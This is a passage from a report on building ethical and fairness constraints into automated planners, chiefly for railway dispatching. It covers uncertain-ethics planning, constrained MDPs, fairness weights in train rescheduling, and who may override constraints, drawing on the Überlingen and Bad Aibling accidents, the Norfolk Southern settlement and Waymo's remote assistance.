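*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that always returns the least unacceptable course of action. For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether somebody looking back could object that another choice would have avoided a moral breach or made it less likely. It then chooses the course with the lowest probability of such an objection.

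Their example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84 per cent chance of dying. If he takes Carla's insulin, he and Carla each have a 25 per cent chance of dying. Taking it scores 1.0 because every outcome breaks the rule against stealing. Waiting draws an objection only if Hal dies, so it scores 0.84. The method therefore selects waiting, which has the lower score.

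Many people would take the insulin. The method also lets stakeholders rank one moral theory above another, which could change the answer. An operator who receives a "least unacceptable" plan should therefore see what the planner counted as an objection, because they might not be able to tell from the score alone that the plan includes a choice they would never make.

### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

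Kolker and colleagues point out that the approach of Lindner and colleagues assumes every action has only one possible result. Train movements are less predictable, since the freight train may clear the shared track in ten minutes or take fifteen because of wet rails.

A Markov decision process is a standard model for such problems. It gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Its solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in every state, so it already covers the case where the freight train turns out to be slow. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a planner that looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a moral principle. The task and the principle are kept in separate parts of the program instead of being combined into one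 score.

They offer three simplified kinds of principle:

- **Forbidden states.** The policy must have zero probability of entering any state on a list.
- **Duties.** Neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a set tolerance.
- **Examples.** The policy may use only actions that a person of good character has demonstrated in the same state.

They tested these on a simulated car making three journeys across a town. They measured the "price of morality", the value the car loses by obeying a principle. In this test, that loss was mostly extra travel time. The price was 15 to 20 per cent when they forbade high speed, and 21 to 28 per cent when they also forbade normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. For a system of duties, it was 16 to 24 per cent with a strict tolerance and 7 to 19 per cent with a loose one. When the car had to follow the example of cautious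 drivers who also avoided highways and places full of students, the price reached 94 per cent on one journey. A railway could calculate the price of a proposed constraint in minutes of delay before adopting it.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, and what it guarantees depends on the kind of principle. If a state is forbidden, the planner must avoid any chance of reaching it. Any train has some small chance of breaking down in a tunnel, so a planner that forbade "hot train stranded in a tunnel" would have to keep every hot train out of tunnels. Duties with a tolerance avoid this problem, but they limit only the average across journeys, so a limit of one neglected duty per journey still allows journeys with two if enough others have none.

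If no policy satisfies the principle, Svegliato and colleagues call the system unrealizable. They advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications and perhaps adjust the model or the ethical settings, if that is safe. This advice is sensible during design, but a dispatcher with two trains at a junction cannot wait for a developer to make those changes.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts, none with experience in ethics, to make a simulated car obey the same moral requirements in two ways. When the experts defined duties and a tolerance, every policy met the requirements and was otherwise as efficient as possible. When they adjusted the rewards, most of the policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Defining duties also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. The study was small, but the team that used the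 penalty of 200 had the same difficulty with rewards.

Separating the task from the principle does not always give the best permitted plan. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write their constraint in formal logic, for example that a robot reaches its goal and avoids a pit with a probability of at least one half. Their algorithm improves the policy step by step within the constraint, but it may stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would be better. On a railway, such a planner could cause avoidable delay while following every rule.

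### Moral rules as action costs

Another approach penalises each morally bad action in a plan. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a language model helps write the rules. The user supplies a planning problem and some broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The model drafts specific rules and explains each one. The user corrects the rules and rates, from 1 to 5, the importance of the good or bad features they involve. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user reviews, and another program converts the code into action costs for Fast Downward, a standard planner.

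The last page shows the resulting plan beside the one the same planner produces without the rules. Dispatchers could use a display like this to see at once which train the rules had held back.

A planner may still break a rule even when doing so adds to the plan's cost. If breaking a rule adds 5 and obeying it adds 6, the lowest-cost plan breaks the rule. Several minor rules can also outweigh a serious one. If the software used the ratings directly as costs, it would break one rule rated 5 to avoid breaking six rated 1. To prevent this, breaking the serious rule must cost more than breaking as many minor rules as any plan could. Anyone who adopts such a tool should check how it turns ratings into costs.

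The underlying method generated code successfully in 82.2 per cent of cases in earlier tests with an open language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The drafted rules scored 0.82 on a measure of how similar texts are in meaning. Newer models write code much more reliably, so the success rate is probably out of date. But a higher rate would not show that the code expresses the rule the user intended. Nor would a high similarity score, because two rules can score as very similar when they differ only by a "not".

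That leaves the user as the main safeguard, and the user has to read planning code. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their intended users are unlikely to know how. A railway would need a programmer to check the code and dispatchers to check whether the resulting plans make sense.

### A guard around the planner

The designs above change what the planner searches for. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) instead puts controls around decision-making software of almost any design. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible in the current situation. The software then chooses an action, and a guard blocks it if it is not one of the permitted types. The guard may also call for a new decision. A moral advisor, who could be a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects the moral module case by case and gives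 a reason each time.

Their example is an AI therapist. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module has a rule to protect private data, including the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the module adds a reporting rule that takes priority over privacy. The patient then asks the therapist not to intervene. The module also has a rule to follow patients' wishes, but no priority between that rule and the reporting rule, so it passes both options on as permissible. This leaves the choice to the software that the module was supposed to constrain. A railway could send such conflicts to the dispatcher instead.

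The strength of the guard's guarantee depends on its check. Jahn and colleagues say this check may be exact in some settings but only probabilistic in others, where an action's outcome is uncertain. They are still developing the full system and have not yet evaluated it.

Like the interlocking, the guard blocks dangerous commands without proposing better ones, so it can enforce prohibitions but cannot fulfil duties. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents an earlier prototype of the same idea, in which a simulated robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge while people sometimes fall into the river. A shield can block moves that would push somebody off the bridge, but the robot has to learn rescue as a separate task. Similarly, a guard on the railway could stop the planner from sending the hot express to a closed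 station, but could not get the train moving.

Dargasz's example also shows why people should examine a priority order before they accept it. If the robot learns that rescue outranks the rule against pushing, it may push one person into the river to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz suggests this is arguably sound moral reasoning. A railway safety manager might well disagree, and would want to know about the priority order before the planner acted on it.

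A guard that checks only the next action can also miss later harm, a weakness Svegliato and colleagues identify in earlier designs. For example, the guard approves the hot express leaving the last station before a blocked tunnel, because the departure itself does no harm. Once the train has left, every remaining option may hurt somebody. GRACE describes permissible actions as whole courses of action, which could help if the guard can predict what each course will lead to.

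### Harms that nobody listed

The model Krarup and colleagues use treats an outcome with zero utility as morally neutral. If nobody has listed "track workers waiting beside a live line" as bad, the planner can satisfy the do-no-harm principle while leaving them there for hours. The Texas electric utilities had the same problem with gas sites missing from their protected lists.

The modeller should also give each harm its own variable, such as "passengers ill", because the markers in the published version of the do-no-harm restriction attach only to bad facts that are themselves variables. If the model instead has a variable called "passengers safe" and treats its negation as the harm, no marker will record it.

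Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers document a system's moral requirements and their limits. If a car's ethical settings cover pedestrians but not wildlife, they say, the owner's manual should explain this. A dispatcher could have a short list of this kind beside the planner's screen. If it showed that the planner accounts for heat in the carriages but not for how long track workers have been waiting, the dispatcher would know to check on the track workers.

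## Writing fairness and priority rules into train dispatching

A planner that only minimises total delay ignores whose trains wait. If one company runs a few slow trains among a competitor's many fast ones, the plan with the least delay may repeatedly hold the slow trains. The company running them then loses customers to its competitor, even though the planner has no rule about either company. Where several train companies share the tracks, the infrastructure manager usually has a legal duty not to discriminate between them, and someone has to express that duty in numbers the planner can use.

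Most of the evidence on writing fairness and priority rules into train dispatching comes from computer experiments with data from real railways and one airport. Nobody has tested how dispatchers respond to the planning systems described here.

### The legal duty

Article 7b, an amendment to the European Union's *Directive 2012/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), requires traffic management to be transparent and non-discriminatory. Decision-makers must also have no conflict of interest. The European Union's 2026 regulation keeps this duty and also requires infrastructure managers' rules for late trains to aim for the smallest overall impact on all types of rail traffic. Infrastructure managers must therefore pursue both low total delay and fair treatment, even when the two conflict.

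Under the regulation, an infrastructure manager may handle late trains either by setting priorities between types of traffic or by optimising a "target function", such as total minutes of delay or the time until service returns to normal. The manager must publish its rules in the network statement, the document that sets out the terms for using the tracks. An unpublished fairness weight in the software would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The first annual timetable under the new framework starts on 14 December 2030.

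None of these articles gives a figure for how evenly delay must fall. A planner that counts every minute alike treats all companies identically, but it may still give one of them most of the delay. A railway that wants to avoid this has to measure results as well as check that the rules are neutral. (The American preference for passenger trains starts from unequal treatment instead.)

Without a figure, staff make up their own rules. *Towards Equitable Rail Service Allocation Through Fairness-Oriented Timetabling in Liberalized Markets* (Muñoz-Valero, Moreno-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with timetable planners at Sweden's infrastructure manager. One planner had received no guidelines on competition and said "it's up to each and every one to decide how to handle it". These planners drew up timetables in advance, and a dispatcher has far less time to think about competition.

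### Train orders as equations

Many dispatching planners use mixed-integer linear programming. "Mixed-integer" means some unknowns, such as times, can take any value, while others must be whole numbers. "Linear" means the formulas only add unknowns or multiply them by constants.

Take the late express and the slow freight train again, and measure time in minutes after 10:00. Let a be the time a train enters the shared track and d the time it leaves, with E for the express and F for the freight train. The earliest entry times and the running times are

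a_F ≥ 0 and a_E ≥ 2

d_F ≥ a_F + 10 and d_E ≥ a_E + 4.

The order of the trains is a single unknown, y, which is 1 if the freight train goes first and 0 if the express does. The headway, h, is the minimum time between one train leaving and the next entering. Two more constraints keep the trains apart:

a_E ≥ d_F + h − M × (1 − y)

a_F ≥ d_E + h − M × y.

M is a large number, such as 10,000. If y is 1, the first line makes the express wait until the freight train has left and the headway has passed. The second line has no effect, because it only requires the freight train to enter after a time that is days in the past. If y is 0, the second line makes the freight train wait for the express, and the first has no effect.

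With a headway of one minute, sending the freight train first makes the express 13 minutes late. Sending the express first makes the express 4 minutes late and the freight train 7 minutes late. That total of 11 minutes is lower, so the solver sets y to 0.

*Non-discriminatory train dispatching in a rail transport market* (Luan, Corman and Meng, 2017) used this method to study fairness on a Dutch line. Luan's doctoral thesis, *Traffic management optimization of railway networks* (2019), gives the equations and results in full. A one-hour problem with 15 trains had about 4,300 unknowns and more than 14,000 constraints. With fixed routes, a commercial solver usually found the best plan in under half a second.

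### Limiting unfairness or pricing it

The first Dutch model limits unfairness with hard constraints. For each company that runs n trains,

company's average delay ≤ (1 + γ) × average delay of all trains + μ ÷ n.

In the experiments γ was 1 per cent, so a company's trains could be only slightly later than average. The 60-second allowance μ keeps trivial delays from triggering the rule. A separate constraint caps the delay of any single train.

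As a side effect, the 60-second allowance gives smaller companies weaker protection, although small newcomers often need it most. The allowance comes to 10 seconds per train for a company with six trains, but 30 seconds per train for a company with two.

The second model puts unfairness into the objective. The planner minimises

λ₁ × average delay + λ₂ × largest company excess + λ₃ × largest train excess,

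where an excess is the amount by which a company's average delay, or a single train's delay, is above the average for all trains. Because the weights only put a price on unfairness, it can never leave the planner without a plan, as the hard constraints of the first model can.

An invented example shows how the two approaches differ. Company A runs six trains and Company B runs two. The planner has found three plans, and for simplicity it measures unfairness as the gap between the companies' average delays.

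| Plan | Average delay, A | Average delay, B | Total delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 min | 9 min | 24 min | 8 min |
| Q | 3 min | 6 min | 30 min | 3 min |
| R | 5 min | 5 min | 40 min | 0 min |

With no fairness rule, the planner chooses P. A hard constraint that caps the gap at 3 minutes rules out P, so the planner chooses Q, which has 25 per cent more delay than P. A cap of 2 minutes also rules out Q and leaves R, which has 67 per cent more delay than P. A small change to the cap can therefore add a lot of delay, and the team that sets the cap may not notice until the delay occurs in service.

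Now suppose the planner minimises total delay plus w times the gap. The scores are

P: 24 + 8w

Q: 30 + 3w

R: 40.

P ranks first when w is below 1.2, Q from 1.2 to about 3.3, and R above that. The weight is the number of extra minutes of total delay the railway will accept to narrow the gap by one minute, a trade-off managers can debate.

A strict priority order is blunter and never selects Q, which many people would probably prefer. If total delay comes first, the planner chooses P, and the gap would matter only if another plan also had a total of 24 minutes. If fairness comes first, it chooses R. The planner chooses Q if the rule allows a tolerance, so that it considers every plan within 25 per cent of the lowest total and takes the one with the smallest gap.

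R also shows what equal averages can involve. Compared with P, it saves B's trains 8 minutes in total and costs A's trains 24.

### What fairness cost on a Dutch line

The Dutch experiments covered one direction of the 50-kilometre line from Utrecht to Den Bosch. Intercity, local and freight trains each represented a separate company. The researchers generated 50 sets of starting delays from patterns fitted to real data and compared their fairness model with simpler ways of deciding the order of trains.

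| How the planner chose | Average delay | Largest company excess | Most delayed train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least average delay | 96 s | 112 s | 461 s |
| First train to arrive goes first | 119 s | 135 s | 601 s |
| Timetable order | 210 s | 54 s | 468 s |
| Least delay for the most delayed train | 99 s | 145 s | 427 s |
| Fairness in the objective, moderate weight | 199 s | 0 s | 437 s |
| Fairness in the objective, high weight | 436 s | 0 s | 436 s |

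The figures are averages over the 50 cases. The last column adds the average delay to the largest train excess that Luan reports.

Treating the three companies equally roughly doubled the average delay. Even so, the moderate weight did better than keeping to the timetable order on all three measures.

The high weight is much harder to defend. It made every train equally late by delaying all 15, and it more than doubled the average delay again. The most delayed train gained about one second. Philosophers call this levelling down, making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Luan acknowledges that the model sometimes delays trains only to achieve equality, and suggests this might be acceptable only under the strictest non-discrimination policy. A railway that mainly wants to protect the most delayed train can minimise that train's delay directly. This method added only four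 seconds to the average delay, but it did not improve fairness between companies.

The version with hard constraints often failed to find a permitted plan. When no train could be more than five minutes late, it found one in only 16 of the 50 cases. A ten-minute limit raised this to 38. With a fifteen-minute limit, every case had a plan and the average delay was 182 seconds, but the most delayed train was almost ten minutes late. The average delay under the five-minute limit was 95 seconds, but this covers only the 16 cases that could meet the limit.

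How much fairness adds to delay also depends on which delays the planner tries to equalise. When it tried to equalise all delay, including the lateness of trains entering the line, which no dispatcher could have prevented, fairness added 127 seconds to the average with equal weights on the three terms. When it equalised only knock-on delay, which trains pass on to one another, fairness between companies added 17 seconds to the average knock-on delay. Counting only knock-on delay also seems fairer, because a company's trains should not be held back to match the delay of a competitor's train that broke down before reaching the line.

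When some types of train have priority, a planner can equalise companies' weighted delays and still leave some trains much later than others. In one experiment, each minute of delay counted as 2 for an intercity train, 1 for a local train and 0.5 for a freight train. The planner made the companies' weighted delays almost equal. But intercity trains were about 4 minutes late on average, local trains 8 and freight trains 15, so the freight company would probably not consider this equal treatment.

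### Seven companies at Doncaster

The Dutch model is designed to be fair within a single hour. Reynolds, Ehrgott and Wang (2023), in *An evaluation of the fairness of railway timetable rescheduling*, argue that this period is too short. An hour may contain only one real decision, such as which of two trains goes first, and one company has to lose. Companies care whether they keep losing, which can't be judged from a single hour.

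The researchers worked with Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's railway infrastructure, on data from Doncaster station in January 2017. Seven passenger companies used the station that month. They divided the daytime traffic into 310 one-hour cases and used a planner to reschedule each one. They then compared each company's score for the month with the best it could have achieved if the planner had served that company alone.

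The planner gave ordinary passenger trains a weight of 0.4 and express trains a weight of 1, because expresses usually carry more people over longer distances. Northern Trains, which ran most of the ordinary trains, did worst. It achieved its best possible score in only 42 per cent of its cases, although its losses in the rest were usually small.

The researchers then changed the weight on ordinary trains at Doncaster. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 made the month fairer, mostly because Northern gained, though two express companies lost a little. Raising it to 1, so that all trains counted equally, made the month less fair than at 0.7. London North Eastern Railway (LNER), an express company, already had a lower score than Northern at 0.7, and its score fell further at 1.

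Efficiency also fell at each step, which was inevitable because Network Rail's definition of efficiency uses the weight of 0.4. The differences between companies were small. The published fairness score implies that a typical company reached about 99.8 per cent of its best result, on a scale where a train loses about 4 per cent of its value by being a minute late. The study covers only one station and three weights. It also did not compare the planner's decisions with those staff made, so it cannot show whether software would treat Northern better or worse than people did.

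Payments can offset some of the unfairness. Network Rail and the train companies already pay each other for delays, depending on who caused them. But as Reynolds and colleagues point out, damage to a company's reputation is hard to price, and the payments do not fully compensate passengers.

Any fairness score also depends on its formula. Muñoz-Valero and colleagues tested several for sharing out timetable slots between companies. Their method produced even allocations in different competitive conditions, unlike a method that maximised the infrastructure manager's profit. One of the formulas, Jain's index, is 1 when everyone receives an equal share:

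(sum of the shares)² ÷ (number of companies × sum of the squared shares).

In the paper's example, one company gets 70 per cent of what it asked for, weighted by importance, and the other gets 90 per cent. The index is then 0.985, which looks almost perfect. To make the index more sensitive, the paper first raises each share to the tenth power, which lowers the result to 0.58. (The paper gives 0.557, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The timetable is the same in both cases, so anyone who reports an index to train companies should also report the shares.

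### Airport slots

Airports have a similar problem when airlines want more landings than the runways can handle. Jacquillat and Vaze (2015), in *Inter-airline Equity in Airport Scheduling Interventions*, rank several aims by priority, including meeting the airlines' preferred times, sharing schedule changes fairly among them and limiting congestion. In their computer experiments, ignoring fairness could produce very unequal results, while including it reduced efficiency little or not at all.

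This is a much better result than the priority orders gave for plans P, Q and R, probably because an airport can move many flights by small amounts. Many schedules are then equally good on the first aim, and planners can use the second to choose between them. With two trains at a junction, there may be no such ties, in which case the second aim would have no effect.

Trials at Zurich airport in May and June 2025 showed that fairness over time is harder. When bad weather cuts an airport's capacity, Europe's air traffic network normally delays arriving flights in their planned order. This spreads delay evenly, but a late flight may cost one airline far more than another. The Zurich system let airlines score the possible arrival times for each flight and searched for the arrival order with the highest total score.

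An airline could try to cheat by giving all its flights enormous scores. Harzfeld, Gruber and colleagues describe conformance rules that guard against this in *Towards a Mechanism for Ensuring Equity Over Time Among Airspace Users*. The rules cap the scores an airline can submit and require each flight's average score to meet a set threshold. They do not guarantee an even result, because an airline that obeys them can still lose out repeatedly if delaying its flights usually costs less than delaying others.

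The team therefore designed a correction that looks back over the previous 20 capacity restrictions. It raises the scores of airlines that have had more than their share of delay and can lower the scores of the others. In September 2025 they tested 120 versions of the correction in a laboratory by re-running 51 restrictions from the trials. The best version reduced their measure of inequality, added up over the series, from 19.06 to 13.63, with a tiny loss in the quality of the arrival orders.

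The worst version reached 29.72, considerably worse than with no correction. It differed from the best version in one setting, which let the scores of favoured airlines fall below zero. By convention, an airline with no delay contributes nothing to the inequality measure, just like an airline with average delay, so the correction treats the two alike. Harzfeld and colleagues point out this limitation and caution that their data come from one airport in one spring. A railway adopting the idea should test it on replays of its own past disruptions before using it in live traffic.

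### Telling a fairness choice from an error

Suppose a dispatcher receives plan Q and can see that plan P would save six minutes. The planner may have chosen Q to protect Company B, or it may have the wrong position for one of the trains. If the screen shows only the recommended order, the dispatcher can't tell which.

Dispatchers would again benefit from seeing the plan the software would choose without the rule. If that plan is P, the software chose Q because of the rule. If it is still Q, the rule didn't change the choice, and the dispatcher should look for a blocked track or bad data. Luan proposes computing the fairest plan and the least-delay plan side by side, so that managers can decide whether the extra delay is acceptable. On the Dutch line, both plans took less than a second to compute, so a control room could probably do the same for each recommendation.

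The fairness rule can use incorrect data, for instance if somebody has recorded a train under the wrong company or logged a breakdown as knock-on delay. To spot such errors, the dispatcher has to know whether the rule compares companies or single trains, whether it counts all delay or only knock-on delay, and how it weights each type of train.

The dispatcher also needs to know the period over which the planner measures fairness. Under a correction like the one designed for Zurich, the planner may favour the company that is already doing best this hour, because that company lost out over the previous 20 disruptions. The recommendation would look wrong to a dispatcher who considered only today's trains. The dispatcher can make sense of it only if the screen also shows the running balance between the companies.

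## Deciding who may override a constraint

An override lets an operator carry out a plan that a constraint forbids, so somebody has to decide beforehand who may use one and on what terms. A badly written constraint can leave a train stuck if nobody may override it, but if every operator may, a tired one who disagrees with a constraint can remove the protection it gives people.

Most of the evidence comes from professionals at work and consists of two fatal accidents, a legal settlement, and disclosures by driverless car companies and their regulators. None of it includes a controlled comparison of different kinds of override rights, so the choice between them has to be based on argument.

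### Four kinds of right

A railway can give its operators one of four rights over a constraint:

- **No override.** Nobody in the control room can force the forbidden plan.
- **Approval.** The operator may override once a second person agrees.
- **Recorded reason.** The operator may override alone but must give a reason, which managers review later.
- **Free override.** The operator may override alone, without explaining.

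The choice depends on how long the operator has, whether the railway can undo a mistake, and who knows more about the situation.

Banning overrides makes sense when a mistake could kill people and the equipment enforcing the constraint can detect something the operator can't. But equipment fails, and a train can't wait at a broken signal indefinitely. A constraint that nobody may override must therefore include its exceptions from the start.

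Requiring a supervisor's approval suits decisions that can wait. If the supervisor takes three minutes to answer the phone and the express is two minutes from the junction, the dispatcher has no override in practice. That may be acceptable if the constraint keeps everyone safe in the meantime, as a red signal usually does. It is much worse for the express with broken air conditioning, because the carriages get hotter while the dispatcher waits. The supervisor also needs information beyond the dispatcher's account, because a supervisor who has only that account will probably agree with it.

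Giving a reason takes seconds, and the operator can do it after the trains have moved. This suits urgent decisions where the operator has information the planner lacks, such as a driver's report that the air conditioning is working again. If dispatchers keep overriding a constraint for the same recorded reason, the constraint probably needs rewriting.

Operators can be allowed to override minor constraints freely when breaking them does little harm, such as a rule that keeps a train at its usual platform. Many of these constraints would work better as soft constraints, since the planner could then weigh the preference against delay and the operator would seldom need to override anything.

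An infrastructure manager can't give anyone a broader right to override a constraint than the law allows. If a statute gives passenger trains preference except in an emergency, the manager can't configure the planner to let a dispatcher ignore that preference at other times.

### Two instructions above Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying west and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying north were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account of the accident, the controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. A third aircraft needed help to land, and the telephone line to its airport was not working. Maintenance had also removed the visual conflict warning from the radar screen.

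Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. It first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
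| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
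| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. BFU concluded that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction had not come first. They had already decided to descend, and the controller's second message seemed to confirm that decision. In that message, the controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

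The crew's manuals gave conflicting guidance. One passage prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction, while another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as a help when there was no contact with a controller. BFU also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident, alongside the late instruction and the night staffing in Zurich.

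The crew had good reason to follow TCAS over the controller. They had about half a minute, too little time to discuss the conflict with the ground. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any instruction, while each TCAS unit was coordinating with the other aircraft. A crew that disobeys TCAS also undermines the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision. The Boeing's pilots descended as TCAS instructed, but the Tupolev was descending too.

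By October 2002, BFU had recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says before, during or after it, unless the situation is too dangerous to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, changed its rules in November 2003 to give the advisory precedence, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a popular account of the accident. BFU was still asking ICAO for uniform and unambiguous procedures in May 2004.

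The wording BFU proposed that month is a good model for other constraints. Pilots should respond to an advisory at once, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. But they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and BFU allowed no exception to this. A pilot who is told to climb but can't may therefore stay level, but may not descend. Doing the opposite of an instruction is different from declining it, because it wrecks the coordination between the aircraft.

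Following the advisory can mean breaking other rules. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, quotes the BFU as explaining that a crew may have to deviate from a controller's altitude instructions and from general right-of-way rules until the conflict is over. So whoever writes a constraint that nobody may override has to say which other constraints it overrides.

Even when a rule is clear, pilots have to be trained to follow it. The Tupolev's crew had received TCAS training but had never practised with it in their airline's simulators, which did not have the equipment. BFU asked ICAO to improve training and to use its audits to check that pilots everywhere respond to TCAS advisories consistently. It also asked for a data link that would show controllers any advisory automatically, because a radio report can come late or go unheard. A railway planner needs the same link in both directions,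 so that if it allows an override, everyone whose plans depend on that constraint finds out immediately.

### A special signal at Bad Aibling

At Überlingen, both crews needed to obey the protective equipment, and one did not. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the railway allowed a dispatcher to override its protective equipment, and the dispatcher did so at the wrong moment.

On the morning of 9 February 2016, two passenger trains were approaching each other on a single-track line. They should have passed each other at Kolbermoor station, which had a second track. The dispatcher, who also controlled the signals, had been playing a game on a mobile phone and lost track of where the trains were meant to pass. German signals have a substitute aspect of three white lights in a triangle, which authorises a driver to pass a signal stuck at red. Dispatchers need it when equipment fails, but they must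 first check that the line ahead is clear. The dispatcher used it to let one train onto the single track while the other was coming the opposite way.

The dispatcher realised the mistake and made an emergency radio call, but pressed the wrong button, so the call did not reach the drivers. The trains collided head-on, killing twelve people and injuring 89. On 5 December 2016 the regional court in Traunstein sentenced the dispatcher to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide and negligent bodily harm.

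The weakness of the special signal was that one person could both decide that the red signal was wrong and act on that decision. When the interlocking does not clear a signal, the equipment may be faulty or another train may be in the way, and the two look alike to a distracted dispatcher. Removing the special signal altogether would have been a poor solution, because a single faulty lamp could then hold up a whole line until a technician arrived.

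Requiring a second person's approval fits this case well. The trains were safe while they stood at red, so a two-minute telephone call would only have delayed them by two minutes. The second person should look at separate evidence, such as the track display or the position reported by the other driver, before hearing the dispatcher's explanation. In the near miss at Heaton Norris, a driver provided this check by chance when they noticed that the points were set the wrong way.

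Someone must also be awake to approve an override. In Zurich, managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. On the night of the collision, three more colleagues were in the control room because of the maintenance work. One was there to support the controller, but the controller did not know what their tasks were. A railway that wants two people to agree before anyone bypasses the interlocking has to roster two people and tell both of them about this duty.

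### Norfolk Southern and the late passenger train

Amtrak runs most of its passenger trains on tracks that freight railways own and control. The law gives Amtrak's trains preference over freight trains, but for decades the government almost never enforced this in court. In July 2024 the Justice Department sued Norfolk Southern, a freight railway, over the Crescent, a passenger service between New York and New Orleans. Norfolk Southern dispatches trains on 1,140 of the route's 1,377 miles.

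Funk and Confino (2024) reported some of the government's examples in *Government says three-quarters of Amtrak trains are late*. One passenger train, ten miles from New Orleans, lost nearly an hour behind a slow freight train. Another waited for three freight trains to pass. According to the lawsuit, only 24 per cent of southbound trains on Norfolk Southern's network reached their destinations on time in 2023.

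Norfolk Southern asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the government's "extreme" reading of preference would produce gridlock, according to *Justice Department, Norfolk Southern settle lawsuit over Amtrak's Crescent* (Stephens, 2025). The only earlier case of this kind, against Southern Pacific in 1979, ended in an agreed order, and neither case produced a final court ruling on what preference requires of a dispatcher.

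The Justice Department and Norfolk Southern settled in September 2025, on terms described in the department's *Norfolk Southern Agrees to Give Amtrak Trains Highest Priority Over Freight Trains* (2025). Norfolk Southern agreed to give all Amtrak trains the highest priority and to train its staff accordingly. Except in emergencies, dispatchers need a supervisor's approval to deny an Amtrak train priority. The company must hand over records of the Crescent train's delays, and its vice president of compliance must certify each year that it is complying with the agreement and the law. Nobody has determined that Norfolk Southern broke the law.

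The settlement lets the dispatcher override a constraint alone in an emergency but requires a second person's agreement at other times. This is sensible because an emergency leaves little time, while an ordinary dispute about train order usually leaves more. While the dispatcher waits for an answer, the lawful default applies and the passenger train goes first. But the dispatcher decides whether something counts as an emergency, so the railway should record those decisions too. Otherwise, dispatchers could start using the emergency exception instead of seeking approval, without anyone noticing.

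The Justice Department's announcement sets no time limit for the supervisor's answer. Suppose the freight train reaches the junction at 10:00, the late express is due at 10:02, and the dispatcher sees at 9:57 that sending the freight train first would keep the whole line moving. An answer at 10:03 would be too late, and if that happens often, the dispatcher will soon stop asking. A planner could help by spotting the likely exception half an hour earlier and sending the supervisor both plans with the delay each would cause.

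Some breaches of the priority rule are not the dispatcher's choice. Funk and Confino note that freight trains are often too long for the sidings, where one train waits for another to pass, and that all the major freight railways regularly run trains more than two miles long. Once such a train is on the line ahead of the Crescent, the dispatcher may have no way to let the Crescent past. Whoever set the freight train's length effectively overrode the priority rule hours earlier, without having to convince a supervisor. To prevent this, a railway would have to apply the constraint when it plans train lengths as well as when it dispatches.

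The Crescent became more punctual before the settlement, while the lawsuit was pending, so the improvement is better evidence of the effect of being sued than of the effect of supervisors' approval. The Justice Department said the train's delay minutes fell by 53 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Amtrak, quoted by Stephens, said that delays from freight trains getting in the way fell by 53 per cent, and that all delays related to Norfolk Southern fell by 34 per cent. Amtrak's version is more detailed and probably the right one.

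### What Waymo's remote staff can command

In the cases so far, people wanted to override a rule or a machine. Driverless cars raise the question of whether a machine may override a person, because their software can reject what a human proposes.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies what their remote staff could do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information and advice, which a truck will act on only when it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

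Waymo described a similar arrangement when it had about 3,000 driverless cars in service. *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote agents on duty at any moment at about 70, roughly one for every 43 cars. The agents wait in a pool until a car sends a request, answer it, and return to the pool, rather than watching particular cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend.

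Waymo's agents can answer a question about the scene or check whether a car is clean. They can also influence its route by marking a lane as closed, requesting a particular lane, or proposing a path, according to Waymo's explanation quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. The car's software evaluates the proposal and may reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

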